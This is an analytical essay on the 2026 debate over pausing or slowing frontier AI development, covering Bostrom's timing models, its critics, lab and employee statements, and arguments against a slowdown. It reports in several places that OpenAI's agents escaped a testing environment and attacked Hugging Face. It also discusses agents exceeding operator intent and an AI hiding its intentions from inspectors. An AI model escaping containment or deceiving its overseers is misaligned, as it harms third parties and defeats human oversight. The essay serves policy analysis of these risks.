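In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause lasts about nine months. If it is 50% today, it falls to about 39% by the time AGI arrives, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 20%. If it is 80% today, the best pause lasts 2.2 years. Bostrom also tries a version in which safety tests inform the decision, and the expected delay is still usually short.

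These results support the second half of Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". To examine the first half, he lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, it is then best to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch five years earlier than otherwise. The risk at launch is about 26% instead of 20%, because this plan skips five years of early safety research. At a starting risk of 80%, being able to speed up does not change the launch date. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the arrival of AGI by much, and thinks a small change in the length of the pause would matter more.

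The short pause follows almost directly from the assumed schedule. Across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 32 of the 44 pauses end exactly when one of the stages ends and progress slows. The pauses would usually be longer if the burst of progress lasted three years, and there would be little reason to hurry without a burst. Bostrom gives sensible grounds for expecting a burst but no evidence of its size. The model also uses the same 2.5% death rate as before, so its pauses are probably too short for that reason as well.

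It also leaves out the danger of the pause itself, because it assumes that all the risk from AI falls at launch. But an AGI could escape during the pause, or someone could steal it, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a testing environment. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and research is cutting it by 25% a year. Under the basic model's logic, a 5% yearly chance of a fatal escape would then cancel the benefit of waiting. Bostrom does test a doubled ordinary death rate after AGI arrives, to reflect dangers such as new bioweapons or war, and this shortens the best pause. Pausing before deployment therefore works only if developers can contain the system they are studying.

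The plan also depends on somebody being able to pause for long enough. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. He worries more about government-imposed pauses, which could go wrong in many ways. But he also thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, if anyone is clearly ahead at all, while the best pause in his model often lasts more than a year. If American and Chinese projects were level, he suggests, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. That would require a joint agreement, which would take a long time to prepare.

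### Whose interests count

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's decision to count only the welfare of people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom's work, calls the paper's conclusions reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and also ignores much of what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Much like Ord, he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

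Häggström also points out that in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom. This result holds only if safety research makes no progress and people value distant years as much as the present one. With a discount rate of only 1.5%, the recommendation changes to never launching.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection on LessWrong. He wrote that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years captures neither wish. He also expected readers to repeat the surgery comparison and the slogan without the assumptions behind them. However, an early notice of the paper, Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), quoted the part of the abstract that states the person-affecting stance.

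Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it should get some weight in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share influence over a decision, and that it is useful to work out what each view implies. As for children, he answered that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. That is a reasonable answer about family members who are alive now, but it does not address the wish that humanity should continue, which no opposing concern offsets. Bostrom said that this wish belongs in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

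Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the stance to that of a person who would kill others to stay alive. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments do put their current citizens far ahead of future people, and often leave them large debts. Another reader defended Bostrom by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The reader also argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress.

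Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct as long as everyone now alive finishes life happily. He is right that the model requires the second view. It gives humanity's survival no weight beyond the lives of people now alive, and hardly anyone holds that view.

Another reader used a thought experiment to show how much this matters. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. The same comparison works for the later models, with smaller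 numbers.

Bostrom responded that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery leaves its survivors and victims in radically unequal positions. Both points are fair, and they partly explain the horror at the second deal. But his equations include neither, so they cannot show by themselves that a given risk is worth taking.

### What happens if future people count

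Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) instead favoured delay. It showed that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Binder applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder's model compares the one-time risk of the launch with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as it would lower the chance that humanity survives until then.

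Binder's rule has almost the same form as Bostrom's, with extinction replacing individual death. If *h* is the yearly background risk of extinction, people should launch when *P* = *h* / (*h* + *r*). Suppose *h* is 0.1% and research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of eight months and a launch risk of 19%. Nearly all of the difference arises because Binder treats a year's delay as a 0.1% chance of losing humanity, while Bostrom treats it as the death of 2.5% of the people now alive.

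In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. People who are already rich gain little from more income, so they have less reason to risk their lives for it. Extra years of life keep more of their value, so the total risk worth accepting is much larger if the AI also lowers death rates. Jones's result supports Bostrom's claim that the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on longer lives than on wealth.

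The result changes even if people give future generations far less weight than Bostrom's earlier work did. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. With an extinction risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away. Life expectancy dropped from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. In every case where the best choice had been to launch immediately, it became a delay of at least four years, or at least 28 years if people would give up half of their life expectancy.

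The reader's 10% figure is an illustration and is not derived from what people say they want. The sacrifice would also achieve nothing if safety research made no progress. Still, the calculation shows that the case for an early launch depends on near-total indifference to future people. Someone who would give up 112 of 1,120 expected years to cut the risk of extinction to a third should reject that case.

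### Other routes to a longer life, and worse outcomes than death

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several readers objected that ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from narrower AI, might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this possibility and finds that if death rates fell to the post-launch level as soon as AGI became available, the 1.3-year pause in the scenario above would grow to 6.3 years. He adds that waiting would become reasonable as soon as people could see a medical breakthrough coming.

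The critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the speed of safety research in detail. Even a smaller improvement, giving people alive today an average of 80 remaining years instead of 40, would lengthen the wait in the basic model from eight months to about six and a half years.

A reader, quetzal_rainbow, suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a slower approach to AGI. He thinks current preservation methods may already work, but almost nobody uses them, and anti-ageing research has been slow. AI might speed up that research before it reaches superintelligence, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. The argument also supports using AI for medicine during a long pause, since less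 advanced systems could provide some of the benefit without the full risk.

The models also treat death as the worst possible result. A reader, cousin_it, argued that a near miss could be worse, for example if a few powerful people gained control of a superintelligence and used it to dominate everyone else permanently. Others replied that machines would remove any economic reason for servitude, but cousin_it answered that powerful people may enjoy dominance for its own sake. The likelihood of such an outcome is a guess, but if a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 49%.

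## The case for preparing a joint slowdown and using it when needed

Scher and colleagues would halt AI development as soon as countries can arrange it, and Bostrom would pause once AGI exists. Many people inside the frontier developers would leave the date open. They want companies and governments to build the means of slowing down now, and to use them together when a trigger shows that the danger has grown. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses a proposal to prepare the United States for automated AI research. He compares this kind of preparation to fitting a vehicle with pedals and sensors, and expects it to make slowing down in a crisis easier.

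People can support this plan without agreeing on how close the danger is. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz writes that until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he thought it was too early to force developers to slow down and that the available tools were poor. He already wanted to prepare, because, like Grace, he worries about how long a halt takes to arrange, and he expects governments that start late to fail or resort to much worse methods. Grace concludes that people should support a pause now, while Mowshowitz would have them support the preparations and decide about the pause separately.

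### What the companies and their staff proposed

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Somebody must first build a working verification system. Anthropic said it would do research toward one, which would also have to stop anyone from secretly using a joint slowdown to get ahead.

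Anthropic could pause immediately, without preparing a joint slowdown. It objects that a lone pause, besides changing who leads, could let less cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. A lone pause also would not start the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. The safety argument has some force, but every developer can make it about its rivals, and they cannot all be the most careful. It also understates what a leader can do alone, because a leader that stops can hold the frontier roughly still until its rivals catch up.

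OpenAI followed four days later with a looser statement. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation to help the world coordinate, including by slowing frontier development when necessary so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. They did not say what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed down. They also listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals, because they believe people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. Earlier, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had only asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

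On 28 July employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. They argued that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

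The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or pause now. They named no trigger or limit and promised nothing on their employers' behalf. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some would go further than the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop.

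The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 4% of employees at three companies had signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The statement is therefore better evidence of the views of the companies' senior scientists than of their workforces as a whole.

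Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signatories were "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, it would close at once. He also asked what use security measures and oversight would be against a superintelligence that improves itself. Mowshowitz shares some of these complaints, but he thinks the vague wording made it possible for so many people to sign. That is probably true, but it also limits what we can infer from the signatures, because a broad coalition for preparing a slowdown may split when somebody proposes to begin one.

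### From an option to an actual slowdown

By September some of the same people wanted to do more than prepare. The first push that month came from five state legislators in New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored AI safety laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators expected AI to move faster than governments, but they did not mean the framework to replace government action.

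They wanted the laboratories to keep cooperating until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. This is a kind of exit condition, although nobody has a common scale for comparing the two.

Three days later, on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the field had shared safety standards. He wanted governments to make such standards mandatory across much of the field, with outside auditors, public agencies or international bodies enforcing them. Meanwhile, OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is.

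Pachocki would combine slowdowns with continued research. He argues that advances in alignment have usually come with advances in capability. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason. He also thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, and considers this the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. He does not claim that greatly speeding up AI research is the right collective choice, but OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

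On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. This went beyond what Anthropic had said in June. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

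Amodei also relaxed Anthropic's condition for a slowdown. In June the company had said that a meaningful slowdown needed leading developers in several countries. Amodei now wrote that democracies could slow down by up to the lead American companies hold over Chinese projects, but that slowing by more would let those projects pull ahead. A slowdown within that limit could begin without China's agreement, but a longer one would still need it, and Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China.

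Ten days after the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models, and Fortune ran the headline "What AI slowdown?" The releases are weak evidence of bad faith, since both companies had probably trained those models before Amodei wrote the essay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, which include outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

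### How a conditional promise works

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although both would do better if they both cooperated. The table uses made-up numbers to show the value to one company of each combination of choices. Its rival faces the same table.

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
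| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company gets more by continuing whether the rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the rival, so both continue and get 1 each, though both would get 3 if they slowed down together.

Suppose each company promises to slow down if, and only if, the other verifiably does. If both keep the promise, they either slow down together, for a payoff of 3 each, or continue together, for 1 each. A careful company gives up little by making this promise, because it rules out the outcome the company fears most, in which it stops and someone else builds AGI.

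How much the companies need to check on each other depends on how much each values racing alone. A company that believes a race could end in loss of control might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4, because winning would not protect it. It would then prefer to slow down whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do so. A company that values racing alone at 4 will cheat even if it is certain that its rival will slow down, unless it expects the rival to notice and resume racing before it gains anything by cheating.

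Conditional promises also need something else to start the slowdown, such as a trigger, a date or a third party that signals both companies at once. If both companies say "we will slow down if you do", both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. Anthropic's June essay acknowledges the need for a trigger but does not propose one.

Until the conditions hold, such a promise commits a company to very little. If a company sees a 5% chance that its rivals will verifiably slow down in the next two years, its expected loss from the promise is one twentieth of what it would lose by slowing down. Anthropic's wording is weaker still, because "We expect that we would" is a forecast of its own behaviour, which the company could revise without breaking a contract or a law. The promise still has some value because critics can hold the company to a public statement, and rivals can learn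 from it that an offer would get an answer. But outsiders can learn more about a company's intentions from the sacrifices it makes before anyone else acts.

### Doubts about sincerity

Anthropic published its June essay days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, linked the essay to the planned share sale and accused Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take". On this view, warnings about self-improving AI are advertising to investors.

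The timing is awkward but proves little, because the advances that alarmed Anthropic's staff also raised the company's value, so an honest warning and a sales pitch could easily have come in the same week. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that OpenAI had also filed for a share sale, but Altman later said, in September, that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale is a bigger sacrifice than issuing a warning, but a much smaller one than delaying a model.

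Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, a question that would remain even if Amodei were entirely sincere. Critics also suspect large developers of using safety rules to keep smaller competitors out, a charge that The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls unproven. A joint slowdown does favour the leader if it freezes every company where it stands, but much less so if it sets a common ceiling and lets the others catch up. A leading company that supported the ceiling would be giving up a valuable advantage, so its choice between the two designs would offer some evidence of its motives.

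Critics have stronger evidence in the companies' lobbying record. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who signed the legislators' statement, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

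OpenAI has since changed its position on some bills. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the company supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation and wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to back. Two concern the independent assessment of AI, one protects young people who use companion chatbots, and one requires gene-synthesis companies to follow screening standards. As Lehane describes them, none of the four would make a developer slow down.

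The federal rules each company wants are more revealing. A reviewer in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's June framework could not block a deployment. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Anthropic has therefore asked for a rule that could hurt its own business. But the power covers only deployment, so a company could still use stronger models internally.

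### Whether the leader could act alone

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives who had signed the employees' statement: "They could just stop." David Sacks, a former adviser to Donald Trump, later dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Huamani and Chan (2026) agree in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but say that competition, the profit motive and Trump's opposition stand in the way of a coordinated effort.

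The programmer Jeremy Howard made a more specific suggestion in posts that Willison (2026) quoted in June. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. He himself does not want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it up to everyone. But he complained that a company that has the best model and says the world should slow down ought to start with itself.

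The frontier would probably still advance under Howard's rule. A rival could use the top model to build a better one and take the lead. The restriction would then apply to the new leader, and the next rival could overtake it. The rule would spread power more evenly, as Howard wants, but it might slow progress only a little.

A narrower kind of lone pause is harder to dismiss. The leading developer could keep its best model out of its own capability research, withhold it from rivals and use it only to study safety, for as long as its lead lasted. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check this without a treaty. It would be a real sacrifice for a company where AI writes most of the code. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone applies mainly to a pause that outlasts the lead, so it is a poor reason to refuse a shorter one.

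### A condition that nobody can yet meet

Anthropic promises to slow down once verification exists, but it also says that the world does not have the decades that earlier arms-control regimes took to build. Together, these statements suggest that the promise may never take effect. Throughout the period when stopping would matter, a company in this position can say that it is willing to stop without ever having to do so.

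Supporters answer that the wait depends on how much work people do now. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, suggests that the United States and China would be enough to start a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but would like laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Geoff Penington of OpenAI warns, however, that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems. The laboratories may therefore need the government's permission.

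The first attempt also doesn't need verification as strict as a nuclear treaty's. A developer that cheats throughout a two-month slowdown gains at most about two months of extra work, while one that cheats throughout a five-year halt could gain an unbeatable lead. Rivals could therefore begin with short slowdowns and rough checks, then lengthen the slowdowns as the checks improve. This would not satisfy someone who thinks alignment needs decades, but it would let the promise take effect before verification is perfect.

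The lack of an agreed trigger is at least as serious an obstacle. An earlier academic proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, tied a joint pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Much of that agreement is probably due to the word "sufficiently", which leaves the threshold undefined. OpenAI and Anthropic now share data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree on how to measure the pace and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

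A deadline would make it easier to tell preparation from postponement. The companies could name a date by which they would have a trigger and a working system of checks. If they didn't have both by then, they would begin a slowdown anyway, lasting no longer than their lead. Neither Anthropic's June essay nor the employees' statement contains such a date.

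## The case against a planned slowdown

Opponents of a planned slowdown do not want companies or governments to coordinate one, so they would set no deadline, trigger or exit condition. They include President Donald Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Some of them think the danger is small or that companies already have it under control. Others take the danger seriously but expect a slowdown to make it worse.

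### Doubts about the danger

On 14 September 2026, Trump told Huang in a public phone call that the companies' warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Researchers have more specific doubts. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic's June figures showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that physical limits would slow self-improvement and that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that AGI needs.

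If the sceptics are right, there is little for a slowdown to prevent, whatever its length or timing. Marcus read the June figures fairly, but METR has since tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. LeCun may be right about what AGI needs, but Pachocki points out that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, even if not in all of them. OpenAI's agents did not need to understand the physical world to attack Hugging Face. Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who wrote that people like him had been wrong about the risk of losing control of AI. Lazar still doubts that it will cause human extinction.

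Zuckerberg and Huang argue that the market already rewards safety. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Zuckerberg says that customers won't use agents that disobey them, and that Meta delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking rivals to do the same. Huang thinks companies should pause if they find that their products are unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. Sam Altman disagrees. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), he acknowledges that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs but says they are well worth it.

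Customers can punish only the faults they notice in products they can buy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so no customer had a chance to reject them first. Zuckerberg adds that companies face heavy liability for harm, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. The market argument also allows some pauses. Huang and David Sacks would accept one by a single company just before a release, but they object to a slowdown that the whole industry coordinates or a government requires.

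### Rivals who carry on

According to Axios, Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the same event, hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). On this view, an American slowdown would only change who built dangerous AI, not prevent it from being built.

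Bessent's argument is strongest against a long American pause that China does not join, but it does not show that China would refuse a joint pause. In November Bessent himself announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments expect to share methods for testing models before release and have agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither measure limits development, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. But the two governments could use the dialogue to discuss limits.

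The argument is also weak against a pause shorter than the American lead. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that in April Bessent put that lead at three to six months. If he was right, American companies could all have paused for two months and probably stayed ahead.

### Lost benefits

A slowdown also delays the good that AI could do. Pachocki hopes that aligned AI will develop new therapies and create material abundance, and Bostrom counts the years of life people would lose while waiting. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown that lowered those expectations could also hurt people financially, even if they never use AI.

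According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Dario Amodei has replied that if AI progress froze, companies would be using perhaps 5 or 10% of the value existing AI can provide. If so, today's models could eventually be worth 10 to 20 times as much to their users as they are now. This is a rough guess from someone who sells those models, but it is plausible because businesses often take years to adopt new technology. Wider use of existing models would still not help a patient whose cure depends on a more capable AI.

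The loss from a halt depends mainly on its length. A one-month halt delays those cures by up to a month, whether it comes early or late, so the loss from a ten-year halt is roughly forty times the loss from a three-month one.

### How a halt could make AI more dangerous

Some opponents fear that a halt would undermine safety. One reason is overhang, the chips and better algorithms that build up while training is paused. Companies also save the money they would have spent, and when the halt ends, a developer can put all of this into a single training run.

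Suppose the hardware available for the largest run grows threefold each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as productive. The power of the largest possible run then grows ninefold a year. After a two-year halt, the first new run could be 9 × 9 = 81 times as powerful as the last run before the halt. Without the halt, developers would have reached that level in smaller steps and could have found faults in the weaker models. Bostrom adds that with a halt, the public would miss the chance to adapt to those weaker models.

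The halt does not make the 81-fold model arrive any sooner, since in this example developers would have had it after two years anyway. It does make the increase more sudden, though probably by less than the example suggests. Pachocki observes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, so a ban on large experiments should slow the algorithms too. The parties could also restart gradually, letting the power of the largest run triple every three months, so that the increase would take about a year. They would have to begin with runs smaller than the old ones, because the algorithms would have improved. A gradual restart would not work if the halt collapsed and everyone rushed to resume at once.

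On the same assumptions, a two-month pause allows a jump of only about 1.4 times, so overhang is mainly an argument against long halts. A late pause could still produce a large jump if AI systems were doing most of the research and continued it during the pause. To prevent this, the pause would have to stop that research as well as training.

A halt could also move AI development out of sight. Bostrom warns that it might continue underground, or in countries that refuse to cooperate. If the rules exempt national security, he expects AI work to shift from companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. Outside evaluators such as METR might lose the access they now have. A few officials or officers with sole control of a powerful AI might use it to seize power.

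Fudan University's analysis treats the US military's May 2026 agreements with eight technology companies as a sign that leading AI research is already becoming more secret. The agreements let the military use the companies' AI on classified networks, which is different from developing new models there. They are weak evidence that research has moved onto those networks, but they show that the military already has suppliers it could turn to.

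A joint halt that bound governments as well as companies would end the military exemption. Bostrom agrees that this could prevent a shift to military work if verification were effective. But it would also make a permanent ban more likely, because development could not continue anywhere. Alternatively, development could continue slowly and in the open, which would give developers less reason to hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. A pause of a few months is too short for anyone to build a secret programme from nothing, but an existing military project that was exempt could use the time to get ahead.

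A halt could also weaken defences against other AI, which is Pachocki's main reason for continuing to train models. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. Someone could instruct a capable agent to do harm, and the agent might go further than its operator intended. AI may also help people engineer pathogens. Defenders would use stronger models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. If careful developers stopped while attackers kept improving, defenders would fall behind.

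This is a good argument against a halt that attackers can ignore, but a much weaker one against a halt that everyone joins. If nobody trains stronger models, attackers do not get them, and defenders have more time to fix weaknesses with the models they have. The defending AI also has to be trustworthy, because it needs wide access to whatever it protects, such as a power grid, and Pachocki himself doubts that alignment is keeping up. He also warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

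The defence argument applies at least as strongly to a late pause as to an early one, because by then more dangerous models already exist and attackers may have stolen copies. A pause on public release can still help defenders if they get the stronger model before most attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to about 40 organisations to review, after saying that it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. By June, according to Fudan University, about 150 organisations had access.

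### Powers that are hard to give back

To halt AI development, a government needs the power to inspect data centres and punish people who break the rules. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that governments might never give up that power. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

Barnett argues that a halt could be hard to end if developers must first prove that a new system is safe. They may be unable to do so, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close inspection. If nobody had met the standard by the deadline, officials would extend the halt. By then the overhang would have grown, so lifting the halt would look riskier than it did at the start. People with other reasons to keep the halt, such as workers who fear for their jobs, may also support extending it. Barnett's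 example is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power in 2011, intending to do so for three months, and ended up abandoning nuclear power.

Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training got cheaper. At 2025 prices, the MIRI treaty would leave clusters costing up to about $500,000 uninspected. Barnett notes that the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. After ten more years at that rate, the same computing power would cost about $16,000 to $50,000. Inspectors would then have to watch small businesses and some private homes, or governments would have to stop chips from improving. Better algorithms would make training cheaper still, and governments could suppress them only by policing research and publication. Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

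Bostrom explains how a halt could last forever even if nobody wanted that. A healthy 40-year-old leader is unlikely to die in the next 20 years and may prefer to enjoy them before gambling on superintelligence. But 20 years later, other healthy 40-year-olds are in charge and have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if many developers could act, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

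These are serious objections to the MIRI treaty, which has no end date, but they are less persuasive against temporary halts in general. Barnett's own list includes moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which scientists lifted within about a year after agreeing on precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Before 2010, Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power, so its moratorium partly restored an older policy. Bostrom's cycle of postponement stops if safety research makes the risk low enough that even healthy 40-year-olds would gain by going ahead.

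The objection that we may never know when it is safe to resume development also applies to continuing it. In *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, on LessWrong, one writer argues that developers who keep scaling have no extra evidence that the next step is safe, except that they are still alive. That is too strong, because developers also learn from the faults of each new model. But the writer is right that the lack of a safety standard is no reason to assume that development is safe.

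Governments can still use this power without a planned slowdown. The White House used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's models in June because, as Garekar notes, there was no law specifically on AI safety. A law with a narrow purpose, court oversight and an expiry date could be less dangerous than powers that officials improvise in an emergency.

A company that pauses on its own needs none of these powers. A government that imposes a short pause needs them only briefly, but the German case suggests that even three months can be long enough for a halt to become permanent. MIRI's treaty proposal warns that a late pause may also need stricter controls for as long as it lasts.

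### Other ways to backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table groups them by mechanism and shows which kinds of pause are most prone to each group.

| Mechanism | What could go wrong | Where the danger is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves or goes into hiding | Development continues in less careful hands; an exemption sends it to the military; treaty members cheat or fight over accusations of cheating | Any halt with gaps, especially a long one |
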